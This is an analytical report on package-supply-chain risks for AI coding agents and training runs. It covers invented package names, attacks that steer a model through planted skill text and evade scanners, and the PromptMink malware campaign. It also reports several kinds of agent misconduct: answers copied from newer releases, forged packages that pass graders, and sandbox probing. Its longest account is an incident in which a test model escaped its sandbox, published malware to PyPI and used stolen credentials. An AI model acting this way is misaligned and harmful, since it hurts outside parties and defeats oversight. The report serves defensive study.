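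Six models without tools had an average error rate of 92.4% when naming the owners of ten projects from 2025 that were popular on GitHub, compared with 0.9% for five famous projects from 2018 or earlier. Most of the newer projects appeared after the models' training data ended. In 27% of the answers about new projects, the model named an owner account that did not exist, which an attacker could have registered.

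The researchers then ran Cursor's command-line agent, which can search the web, with three models and five recent projects. The agent found the right repository in 877 of 939 runs (93.4%) when it searched first, but in only 4 of 442 when it did not. The agent decided when to search, so this was not a controlled experiment, but chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

Whether an agent searched depended on the model and on how the user worded the request. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs when told to "clone" a project, but in 2% when asked to print a command for cloning it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 21% of runs when told to clone the project and in 49% when asked for the command. For one project whose name resembled others, Gemini searched every time and still chose the wrong address in 55% of runs.

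Spira and colleagues call the attack that exploits these errors adversarial hallucination squatting, or HalluSquatting. To test it, they registered the owner name that models most often invented for one popular project, and put a README and a script there that imitated an attack on their own test machines. They tested six coding assistants, with 20 trials for each setup. The assistants downloaded the planted repository in 35% to 100% of trials, and the planted instructions succeeded in 20% to 65% of all trials. No assistant refused to run the script because of what it contained.

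Researchers found similar errors when users asked personal assistants to install skills from ClawHub, a marketplace for the assistant OpenClaw. In 127 of 140 trials (91%), the assistant requested a skill identifier that nobody had registered. That rate applies only to the 14 skills tested, most of which the researchers chose because their names were easy to confuse.

These rates do not apply to PyPI, where a package is identified by its name alone, without an owner. npm's scoped packages are a closer match, because an agent that knows only the short name has to guess the scope, but the researchers did not test them.

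### Does a live lookup solve the problem?

Two kinds of lookup are easy to confuse. An agent can ask the registry whether a name exists, or it can search documentation and the web for the right name. The registry check is simpler, but it protects against almost nothing:

| Bad install | What the registry check returns |
|---|---|
| 1. An invented name nobody holds | No such package |
| 2. An invented name an attacker holds | The package exists |
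| 3. A lookalike of a real name | The package exists |
| 4. A private name shadowed in public | The package exists |
| 5. A real package with a malicious new release | The package exists |
| 6. An install redirected to an attacker's index | Usually, the package exists |

The check gives a warning only in case 1, when pip would have failed anyway. It is still useful when an agent writes a name into a file without installing the package, because it stops an invented name from reaching the next person who uses the file. In the other cases the check can do harm, because the agent may tell the user that it verified the package when it has only confirmed that somebody registered the name. Park makes the same objection and calls the result a false sense of security.

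Searching for the right name is more useful, because it can stop the agent from relying on a wrong memory. But the agent then trusts public text, which can also contain bad names. A search could have found one of the repositories that copied react-codeshift, or a company's llms.txt file with an unregistered name, and either would have supported the mistake. An attacker can also write the text that the agent finds.

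### Text and packages written to persuade an agent

A slopsquatter has to wait for a model to invent the right name. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, studied attackers who choose the name themselves and get a model to recommend it. They call this dependency steering. The attacker adds a few sentences to the instructions in an agent skill, and the user installs the skill. When the user later asks for ordinary code, the model includes the attacker's package.

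The researchers tested five open models on Python questions from the 2024 hallucination study. They first added a plain recommendation of a chosen package to a harmless skill. They then had other language models write and improve the added text over ten rounds, often in the style of a company security rule. The table gives the share of answers whose code or install instructions included the package.

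| Model | Plain recommendation | Improved text | Improved text, Stack Overflow questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1% | 78.6% | 39.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11.7% | 35.1% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 66.7% | 89.7% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 61.3% | 93.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 87.5% | 100% | 62.1% |

The first two columns of figures use questions that a language model wrote about popular packages. The largest Qwen model was the easiest to steer, perhaps because it follows instructions best. The models tended to correct misspellings, so when the chosen name was a misspelling of a real package, a plain recommendation worked in at most 14% of answers. The improved text worked in 61% to 100%.

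Liu, Hsu and colleagues got these rates with their stealth requirements switched off, although they present the attack as hard to notice. When they removed the package's name from the skill or heavily disguised it, the model never produced the package. A user or scanner can therefore look for unfamiliar package names in a skill, though this would be tedious in a long skill with many legitimate packages.

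Most existing scanners did not flag the skills. Of three scanners that search for suspicious patterns, two found nothing and one reported a low risk. Of four that use language models, one flagged the skills. A commercial tool that runs the skill in an isolated environment flagged them all. The researchers then used the scanners' warnings to rewrite a skill for one model. The language-model scanner no longer flagged it, and the commercial tool lowered its rating from malicious to suspicious. The rewritten skill still worked in 66% of answers.

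The experiments examined only the text of the models' answers, without commercial agents, web search or actual installs. They show that a skill can change what these models recommend, but not how often an agent would install the recommended package.

The closest known case outside a laboratory is PromptMink, a malware campaign on npm. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes the campaign. Its publisher, ReversingLabs, sells tools for scanning software packages and recommends them in the article. The attackers published two layers of packages. Those in the first layer provided real cryptocurrency functions and contained no malware themselves, but their many ordinary dependencies included a package from the second layer that stole passwords, keys and wallet details.

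This arrangement let the attackers replace the malware without losing the bait package's reputation. When npm removed one second-layer package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under another name that day and pointed the bait package to it. ReversingLabs counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months. It attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, because of similarities to the group's earlier attacks.

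On 28 February 2026, a commit (a recorded change to a project's code) added one of the bait packages to an automated cryptocurrency trader. The commit named Claude Opus as a co-author. The headline of Pezo's article goes slightly further than this evidence, because the commit added only the bait package, and the malware came with it as a transitive dependency. The co-author label also does not show whether the model or the programmer chose the package.

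Pezo suggests that the attackers were mainly after coding agents. The packages' READMEs contained long boasts about how well the packages worked, which could persuade a model looking for a good match. A month before the commit, a bot on Moltbook, a website where AI agents post, had written that the same bait package had a function it needed. These two cases are consistent with his suggestion, but a boastful README can persuade a person too. He also writes that the packages deceived agents more successfully than humans, but gives no counts to support this.

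PromptMink is closest to case 5 of the six bad installs, except that the attackers owned the bait package from the start. The bait package had been on npm for about five months by the time of the commit, so a registry lookup would have shown an established package that worked as described. A check of only the names in the install command would also have missed the malware, which was in a package the command did not mention.

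## What live installation can do to a training or test run

PromptMink's bait package entered one known project through one commit. Companies that train and test models run installs on a far larger scale, and nobody approves the individual commands. The argument that live installation endangers these companies has five premises:

1. The rollout can reach a public registry.
2. Some of its install commands fetch something that an attacker controls.
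3. Installing the package, or using it afterwards, runs the attacker's code.
4. The container holds or can reach something of value, such as access keys, shared caches, internal services or the results of the run.
5. Nobody notices in time to prevent the harm.

The harm occurs only if all five conditions hold in the same rollout, so a company that reliably prevents one of them is safe from it. Each common objection, such as that containers are disposable, disputes one of these conditions.

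### Reaching a registry

Access to registries varies by company and by task. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandboxes, or isolated environments, in which the company DeepSeek trains and tests its models. The program that requests a sandbox also lists the outside services the sandbox may contact. In the paper's example, a task may use PyPI but not npm. A filter in the operating system rejects traffic to any service not on the list. DeepSeek also runs package mirrors, so a sandbox may download packages from the company's own server. This adds little protection if the server passes on whatever PyPI currently holds, including a package that an attacker uploaded an hour ago.

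Test harnesses also differ in how much network access they allow. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post for the coding company Cursor, describes a strict harness that blocks the network by default but lets agents install from approved package registries. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It revises SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that tests whether agents can make changes that real software projects later made. While the agent works, its container can contact only the service that runs the model. The network is open during setup, and it opens again for grading because 32 of the 642 tasks download something at that stage. If a grading script installed packages from a list that the agent had edited, a bad name in the list would take effect after the agent had finished.

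Where the task allows it, designers can put every package into the image beforehand, so that rollouts need no registry. But a person did not necessarily choose those packages. Huang and colleagues write that building environments by hand is impractical at DeepSeek's scale, so agents build them. An agent sets up a sandbox interactively, the platform saves a snapshot, and later rollouts start from it. A malicious package installed during setup would then be present in every one of those rollouts, even with the network closed.

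Huang and colleagues describe rules that keep these environments from slowing the shared cluster, a platform that checks their quality, and a clean-up that removes leftover answers. How much a prebuilt image protects the company depends on whether these checks also cover where the packages came from. In one week of early 2026, the platform served 11,266 base images for containers, too many to inspect one by one, and more than 155,000 workspaces, each holding the code and dependencies for one task.

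### Fetching something an attacker controls

All but the first of the six bad installs can deliver an attacker's code. For invented names, the evidence is the 25 registrations Churilov found, at least one of which carried malware. Malware is also common among new packages generally. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports a trial of a malware detector on PyPI from March to June 2024. The detector found 219 malicious packages, and PyPI's administrators confirmed and removed all of them. PyPI gained 8,249 new packages in that period, so the detector found about one malicious package for every 38 new ones, and it may have missed some. The 219 packages drew 39,420 downloads in three months, or about 180 each, though download counts include automated traffic.

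Training tasks mostly use well-known projects, whose dependencies have correct names. This makes invented and misspelled names rarer, but it doesn't protect a run from a malicious new release of a real package.

Malware can stay on a registry long enough for an install command to fetch it. Registries sometimes remove it quickly, and the malicious versions of ua-parser-js lasted only hours. But *CHASE* (2026) cites a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. A company that installs through a mirror can also receive a package that PyPI has already deleted, unless the mirror processes deletions too. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports that the mirror at Tsinghua University held more than 2,010 affected versions.

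### Running the attacker's code

In the 2024 data, 94.4% of the malicious PyPI packages attacked during installation, usually through code in setup.py. npm's newer block on install scripts protects a rollout if the agent installs a package but never uses it. In most rollouts, though, the package's code still runs when the agent imports it a few steps later, and the grading script may import it again.

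### What the container holds and can reach

Two objections concern this premise: containers are disposable, and they contain no secrets.

Deleting containers after use limits how long malware can stay. Half of DeepSeek's containers last less than 17.4 minutes, and about one in a hundred lasts more than three hours. But malware that copies keys and environment variables, like the torchtriton package, needs only seconds. DeepSeek also runs short, simple tasks in pre-created containers that it reuses. Huang and colleagues describe the clean-up between these tasks as "best-effort", so code from one task could affect the next if the clean-up missed it.

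Keeping secrets out of the sandbox is the better defence. DeepSeek keeps its training machines and its sandboxes on separate networks, with a single gateway between them, and runs its containers inside virtual machines as an extra barrier. Malware in such a sandbox would not find the model's files on the same machine. Other setups may expose more. For example, a harness that runs inside the container needs a way to call the model, which may be an access key.

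Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's agents, while looking for answers, scanned for reachable mirrors, read the logs of the program that controls the sandbox, sent it forged messages and tried to overwrite the command shell. One agent tried to bypass the file controls by swapping the contents of two files, which corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. A package installed by an agent usually runs with the agent's permissions, so a malicious package could attempt the same things deliberately. DeepSeek has since added controls on files, internal connections and network traffic. Huang and colleagues say these limit cheating but are no general defence against destructive behaviour, such as triggering faults in the operating system.

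A container with nothing to steal still has computing power that attackers can use. Bagmar and Saraf cite the attack on Ultralytics, a Python package with 8.9 million downloads a month, in which attackers used a proposed change labelled as documentation to get cryptocurrency-mining releases published. One unit of DeepSeek's platform has about 30,000 processor cores, which would interest the same attackers.

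A malicious package could also falsify a run's results, although few thieves would have a reason to. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro graded an agent's work in the sandbox the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and receive full marks without changing any code. A malicious package could make the same replacement. Grading in a fresh container prevents this.

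### Noticing in time

DeepSeek's platform starts about 3 million sandboxes a day per unit, so people can look at only a tiny fraction of them. Companies mostly watch scores instead. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, a post by the AI company Poolside about its own training, describes a model in training whose score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% over one weekend, to about 64%, while its scores on other benchmarks did not improve. The staff suspected cheating at once and found that the agents were copying solutions from the project's stored history.

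The staff noticed because the score changed. A package that copies a key but otherwise works as described would not change the score. The company might learn about it only when the registry announced that it had removed the package, and would then need records of which rollouts had installed which versions. Disposable containers make this harder because the evidence is deleted with them unless the platform keeps logs elsewhere.

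Huang and colleagues list many ways in which agents cheated or damaged their sandboxes. None involved a malicious package, so their report supports several premises of the argument that such packages can harm a run but gives no example of it happening. In the July 2026 PyPI case, the test harmed the public instead, because the agent published the missing package itself.

### A rough calculation

How many malicious installs should a company expect? Suppose it runs one million rollouts, agents name five packages in each, and 4% of those names are invented, in line with Churilov's range of 3.6% to 5.0%. That gives 200,000 invented mentions. Suppose also that each one leads to an install attempt, and that the share pointing to malware is one in 2,282, since at least one of Churilov's 2,282 names was later registered with malware:

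1,000,000 × 5 × 0.04 ÷ 2,282 ≈ 88 malicious installs

This assumes the malware stays available for the whole run. If it is available for only one day in 180, the expected number falls to about 0.5.

That half is an average of very different outcomes. At 10,000 rollouts an hour, a million rollouts take about four days. If the malware were available for a single day at a random point in the 180 days, it would miss the run about 97% of the time, and the company would have no malicious installs. In the remaining 3% of cases, the company would have up to 21.

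The share of mentions that point to malware is the weakest input, because Churilov counted distinct names, and some names come up far more often than others. The name with malware was not among the 104 that all five of his models invented. If it came up as often as the average name outside that group, the estimate of 88 would fall to about 53. If an attacker had registered one of the 104 instead, the estimate would rise to about 816. If the 22 registered packages that Churilov did not inspect were all malicious too, the simple calculation would give about 2,000.

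If an attacker takes over the account of a popular real package's publisher and replaces the latest release for three hours, while 10,000 rollouts an hour install that release, there will be 30,000 malicious installs. That is more than 300 times the 88, even though the agents named the right package every time. The assumed rate is not extreme for a large company. DeepSeek's 3 million sandboxes a day average 125,000 an hour, so 8% of them would have to install the package to reach it.

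Neither total measures damage. If thousands of containers are identical, the first malicious install gives a thief nearly everything the others could. The number of installs matters mainly because it raises the chance of at least one malicious install. After that, the damage depends on what a container can reach.

Most of the inputs are assumptions:

| Input | Value used | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
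| Packages named per rollout | 5 | None for agents in training |
| Share of names that are invented | 4% | 3.6% to 5.0%, for models without tools |
| Invented names that lead to an install attempt | All | None |
| Share of invented mentions that point to malware | 1 in 2,282 | One confirmed name, 22 packages not inspected |
| Time the malware stays up | All of the run, or one day in 180 | Single cases, from hours to more than three years |
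| Rollouts per hour that install one package's latest release | 10,000 | None |

The agents' real rate of invented names could be far below 4% if they look names up first. The calculation also leaves out lookalike names and redirected indexes, which would add to the total.

### Releases that break tasks

Live installation can also spoil a run even when nobody is attacking it. If a task installs the latest version of a library, a new release can change the task even though nobody has edited it, which researchers call drift.

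*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on a command line. The benchmark's makers had reviewed the tasks and tested them for loopholes before release, yet within months users had filed more than 50 reports of defects. The audit found 28 tasks that needed repair. Drift, which includes changes in public interfaces, web pages and package versions, affected 43% of those, or about 12 tasks. Because that figure includes more than package changes, it is an upper limit on the harm from packages.

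Drift is hard to spot by reading a task. The cheaper AI auditors in the study agreed poorly on which tasks had drifted, scoring 0.21 to 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Buchanan and colleagues therefore rerun each task's known correct solution to see whether it still passes. This catches a release that breaks the task but not one that makes it easier, because the correct solution still passes.

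*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from Poolside, also notes that many Terminal-Bench tasks download from outside registries, and that running the benchmark at scale easily exceeds the registries' request limits. Some dependencies had also become outdated or been withdrawn, and Poolside moved numerous tasks to newer versions. *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark in which agents repair failing automated builds, describes periodic rechecks of its tasks for this reason. When a package version is no longer available, the benchmark's maintainers switch to the nearest configuration that works and add any code changes needed to fix new failures to the official answer. This keeps the task solvable, but scores from before and after the change do not measure exactly the same thing.

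In training, these failures add noise to the reward. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times and writes a correct fix each time. Three attempts exceed the registry's limit, cannot install a library that the tests need, and score 0. The other five score 1. Many training methods compare each attempt with the task's average score, which here is 0.625, so each success counts as +0.375 and each failure as −0.625. If the eight answers were identical, these would cancel out and the model would learn nothing from the task. In practice the answers differ in small ways, and training favors the details of the five that scored 1 over those of the other three, even though those details did not affect the scores.

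Random noise of this kind mostly slows learning. Failures that depend on what the agent does are worse. An agent that installs more packages will exceed the limits more often, so training could teach the model to avoid installing packages, even ones it needs. Huang and colleagues warn that an outage of a package mirror can make agents fail and corrupt the reward. DeepSeek runs several copies of each such service, and if one fails, the network redirects requests to the others within seconds.

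### Packages that vanish

When a package disappears, some agents fake what they cannot download. When Dan and colleagues blocked network access, Gemini 3.8 Flash invented checksums or edited the local store of downloaded packages in three tasks in the Go programming language. Claude Opus 5 and the open model Inkling each forged a version of a package that they could not fetch. All of these attempts passed the tests in the agent's sandbox but failed in a clean container, where the forged files were missing. A training run that graded in the agent's sandbox would have rewarded them.

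Deleting a package can also give an attacker an opening, because PyPI lets anyone register the deleted package's name. A task that still requires the package fails until someone registers the name, and then it installs the new owner's code. An old set of tasks may therefore become less safe over time, even if every package name was correct when the designer wrote it.

### Newer releases that contain the answer

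Many coding benchmarks give the agent a real project's code from before a bug was fixed and ask it to fix that bug. The project has usually published new releases since then. An agent with access to the registry can install the project's latest release, open the corrected file and copy it.

Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's agents installed newer releases of packages to find existing versions of the code they had to write, and used download servers for Go packages to retrieve code from GitHub. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on one of its models, also mentions answers leaking from package mirrors. Neither report gives a frequency. If a task designer blocks GitHub but leaves the registry open, agents can still find answers through the registry.

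There are better counts of copying in general. Jain used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks. In 57% of them the agent found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it found the fix in the project's stored history. When Cursor restricted both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That restricted setup still allowed installs from package registries, so the lower score may include some fixes from newer releases.

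A model that copies a solution may still be able to solve the task without copying. Dan and colleagues describe a model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The original score did not distinguish these tasks from the other 114.

Newer models may copy answers less often. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 successful attempts on five benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with confirmed cheating rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. It was 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the cheating used the stored history, not packages, and the models did not all run under the same conditions, so the drop may not apply to other ways of cheating, such as through packages.

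Prebuilt images can also leak answers. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a task for the security company Endor Labs in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to repair a fault in Mako, a Python package for generating web pages. The instructions forbade web searches and the use of the stored history. The agent found a corrected copy of Mako among the packages already installed for the project's tests and copied the relevant code character for character. Only 6 of the 182 instances of cheating that Compagna confirmed were of this kind, while 137 came from the model's memory of its training data. Designers still have to check the package versions inside an image, even if the agent installs nothing.

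### One invented name with three possible owners

In this example, an agent in training has to add a function to a program. It invents a package name, N, and tries to install it. Only the owner of N varies between versions of the rollout.

| Owner of N | What the install delivers | Reward | Harm to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | An error | 0, unless the agent finds another way | None |
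| A researcher | A harmless package with working functions | 1 | None |
| An attacker | The same functions, and code that copies keys | 1 | Any keys in the container |

If nobody owns N, the mistake can affect the reward because the agent may waste steps or submit a program that cannot run. But if it switches to a real package in time, it can still score 1, and the reward then does not reflect the invented name.

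The reward doesn't depend on whether the package came from the researcher or the attacker, because the tests check only whether the program works. If both packages are empty, the program fails when it calls a missing function, and both rollouts score 0. The rewards differ only if one package works better than the other, regardless of which is safer.

During training, a score of 1 makes the model more likely to choose N again. This resembles oracle poisoning but needs no package list, because the test result acts as the label. It also favours careful attackers, because the model learns to install a malicious package that works well and to avoid one that breaks the program.

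Auditing the agent's behaviour might not help. Luo and colleagues count a pass as cheating only if the agent got around the evaluation, did so knowingly, and meant to affect the grade. An agent that installs the attacker's package by mistake and then writes a good solution meets none of these conditions, so the pass would count as legitimate.

A company can use other signals alongside the tests. When an agent crashes its environment, DeepSeek counts the attempt as a failure and sends the training system a separate "repercussion" signal. That signal would miss a package that copies a key and exits, because the environment doesn't crash. Bagmar and Saraf's method, which lists the packages that ended up in the environment and the index each came from, would catch more, since N would appear as a package the project never asked for. But the list would look the same whether the researcher or the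 attacker owned N.

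## A test agent that published the missing package itself

An agent that finds an unregistered package name can also register it. Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to approved organisations, did this during a security test, and its malware ran on strangers' machines.

### The incident

The first account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret information. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, ran the environment. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where it could look, but a configuration error had left the environment online. Anthropic ran the test without the filters that block hacking in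 its released models because it wanted to measure what the model could do.

Within its first 70 actions, the model reached the real internet and read setup instructions that named a Python package missing from PyPI. It planned to publish malware under that name and wait for the fictional company's machines to install it.

The agent then spent most of the session trying to get past PyPI's account checks. It needed an email address, and the email services it tried first required a phone number. It looked for a free number, then for money to buy one, but found neither. Eventually it found an email provider that PyPI accepted, opened an account and uploaded the package. About 1,300 of the run's 1,881 actions came between its first attempts to get an address and the upload.

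PyPI's own security systems removed the package. The July post says it was online for roughly an hour, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a longer study from September, corrects this to less than an hour. Before its removal, 15 real systems had installed and run it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs packages to check them for malware. The scanner exposed the company's login details, and the model used them to enter a live database. When the session ran out of time, the model was preparing another malicious package.

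Neither account gives the name of the package, the name of the security company, or the date of the run. Aikido has identified a package it believes was the one, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

In one of the other two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In the other, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped after recognising that the company was real.

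### Did the model think it was in a simulation?

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, because it did not recognise the genuine authorities vouching for its secure connections and because the systems gave the year as 2026. When scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

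In July, Anthropic took this reasoning to be what the model believed and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the model's own statements. Its researchers had since shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only 1% of its actions. In 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the rest it ignored the question.

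The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, that share had fallen to near zero, even though there was more evidence that the internet was real.

This is good evidence that the model interpreted the available information in a way that let it continue. It is less clear whether the model privately doubted that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found some signs of doubt in the model's internal activity, but treats them as weak evidence because the tools that read this activity can be wrong. The answer affects the remedy, because better information would help a mistaken model more than one that ignores the information it has.

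### How Anthropic found it

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its security evaluations and began searching its records for tests in which Claude had reached the internet. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. By the next day, Anthropic had found the three incidents, which involved six runs. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July.

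Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but these figures don't give the chance that a model with an open connection will attack somebody, because Anthropic does not say how many runs had a working connection. The search, which an AI agent carried out, also missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in them, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a third party's systems in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found no other case as severe.

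Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that Anthropic had not said which models, dates and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic earlier. He also argued that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic's later tests partly support him. One of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the PyPI case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the internet was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behaviour.

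### Missing names in test files

The package name in the setup instructions may not have been a hallucination. A test designer may have planted it, since registering it is a plausible way to solve the exercise, though Anthropic is unsure whether it was the intended way. A planted name is harmless if the registry is simulated. If the test can reach the real PyPI, outsiders could install what the agent publishes under that name, or the agent could install a malicious package that an outsider has published under it.

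An outsider can register the missing name to attack the agent, as in slopsquatting. In this exercise, a fictional employee was supposed to install the package periodically. If that employee's machine installed from the real PyPI, anyone who claimed the name first could have run code inside the test. The risk is greater for public benchmarks, because attackers can read the files and collect the missing names. Private tests expose less, but each failed install can still leave the name in the registry's logs. Some of Bagmar and Saraf's test projects named packages that nobody had registered, so anyone who claimed one could attack people who rerun that test with live installation.

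An agent can also harm outsiders by registering the missing package's name itself. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analysed the July disclosure, points out that the agent never reached the 15 systems, which fetched the package from PyPI in their normal work. A filter blocking the agent from those companies' servers would therefore not have protected them.

Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which deliberately install new packages to inspect them. The vendors would probably have installed this one whatever its name. The missing name gave the agent a reason to publish but apparently didn't attract any of the installs, so they don't show how many people would have installed the package by mistake. A new package can collect installs within an hour even if nobody wants to use it, which is a reason to discount small download counts in slopsquatting experiments.

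If the package had stayed up longer, it could have reached other victims, including companies that use the same name for a private package. A later agent running the same test would also have found the name taken and might have installed the first agent's malware. Runs can affect each other. Opus 4.7 found user accounts in the real company's system it attacked, and Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left them there.

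### Which single change would have prevented the harm?

Cutting off network access is the most reliable safeguard. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation would also have stopped outsiders from using the missing package name to attack the agent. But isolation was already the plan, and neither company knew it had failed. Even correctly configured isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

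Blocking uploads at the network while allowing downloads would have stopped the package at the last step, if the block covered every route out. Mythos 5 reached the internet with login details it found inside the exercise, so a filter on the expected route might have missed the upload. The block would not have stopped the other models' attacks, which did not depend on publishing a package.

Reserving the name would have defeated this plan. A test designer could publish an empty package under each missing name or ask PyPI's administrators to prohibit the name, and either would also keep outsiders from claiming it. The agent could still have published a package under a different name, and the same scanners would probably have run it, but the agent would have had less reason to do so because the fictional employee installed only the one package. A designer can also reserve only the missing names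 they know about.

Telling the model the truth is the one change that researchers have tested. They replayed parts of the transcript with small edits:

| Edit to the transcript | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to the plan | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before |
| Stated outright that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
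| Reminded it to use only the systems named in the task, immediately before its next action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |

A plain statement before the upload would therefore probably have prevented it, while hints would not. The replays started from selected points and covered only a few steps, so they don't show whether a warning in the original prompt would have stayed effective for 1,881 actions.

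Another case gives reason for doubt. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. The model tried to get malicious code into a real GitHub project run by strangers, and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model began the attack in 83% of replays without a warning about harm to real people, and in 13% with one. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real.

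Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, gives the same 83% but compares it with rates of 0% to 13% for three other models, so the effect of the early warning is less certain than the rest. Both articles describe a model that carried on after learning that its targets were real. This evidence suggests that telling a model its targets are real helps most before it has started, and that a test should not rely on this alone.

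The harm also depended on the scanner. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic Incident*, argues that a machine that runs unknown packages should hold no credentials and be unable to send data to unfamiliar addresses. His company, StepSecurity, sells this kind of protection, but the argument is sound. With these restrictions, the malware would still have run, but there would have been no credentials for it to steal.

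### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused external security evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that checks for attempts to probe or leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.

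It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before each evaluation.
- Before the real runs, the model tries to break out under close supervision, without internet access.
- The tester confirms that the exercise has a solution, because agents faced with an impossible task often look for one elsewhere.
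- The prompt says which systems and actions are allowed.
- A monitor watches the run and ends it if the model goes beyond those limits.

Testers must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that there is no access. When the configuration failed, the claim in the original prompt became false and gave the model a reason to treat the real internet as a simulation, whereas an instruction would still have applied.

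None of these rules requires testers to check their files for unregistered package names. Irregular told Axios in July that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*), but the published accounts do not describe any changes it made on its own.

Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models. Mythos 5's training omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because Anthropic feared they made the model lazy, and the company now calls the omission a mistake. In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The software running these simulations actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary tests are probably lower. The newer models took such actions only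 after correctly concluding that the setting was simulated.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic itself. The company has published the transcript of the PyPI run, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents. METR's November report on Anthropic is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

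## Mirrors and allowlists: limiting what an agent can fetch

Cutting off the network protects a run from bad packages, but the agent can then install only what the designer put into the image. Companies that want to give agents more freedom can have them install from a mirror, restrict them to an allowlist of addresses or packages, or both.

A mirror doesn't limit what an agent can install if the agent can still reach the public registry, because an install command can name a different index. Claude Science, an Anthropic application in which Claude builds environments for data analysis, accounts for this. Anthropic says that when a company sets up a mirror for Python packages, the application removes PyPI's addresses from the list its sandbox may contact. The npm addresses stay on the list, and users can add PyPI's back.

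### Four kinds of mirror

The word "mirror" covers four arrangements that protect against different things:

- A full copy holds every package on the registry, and a program updates it on a schedule.
- A caching proxy starts empty. It fetches a package from the public registry when a machine first asks for it and keeps the files for the next request.
- A curated index holds only the packages that somebody has approved.
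- A snapshot holds the registry as it stood on one date and does not change afterwards.

The table runs each of them through the six bad installs.

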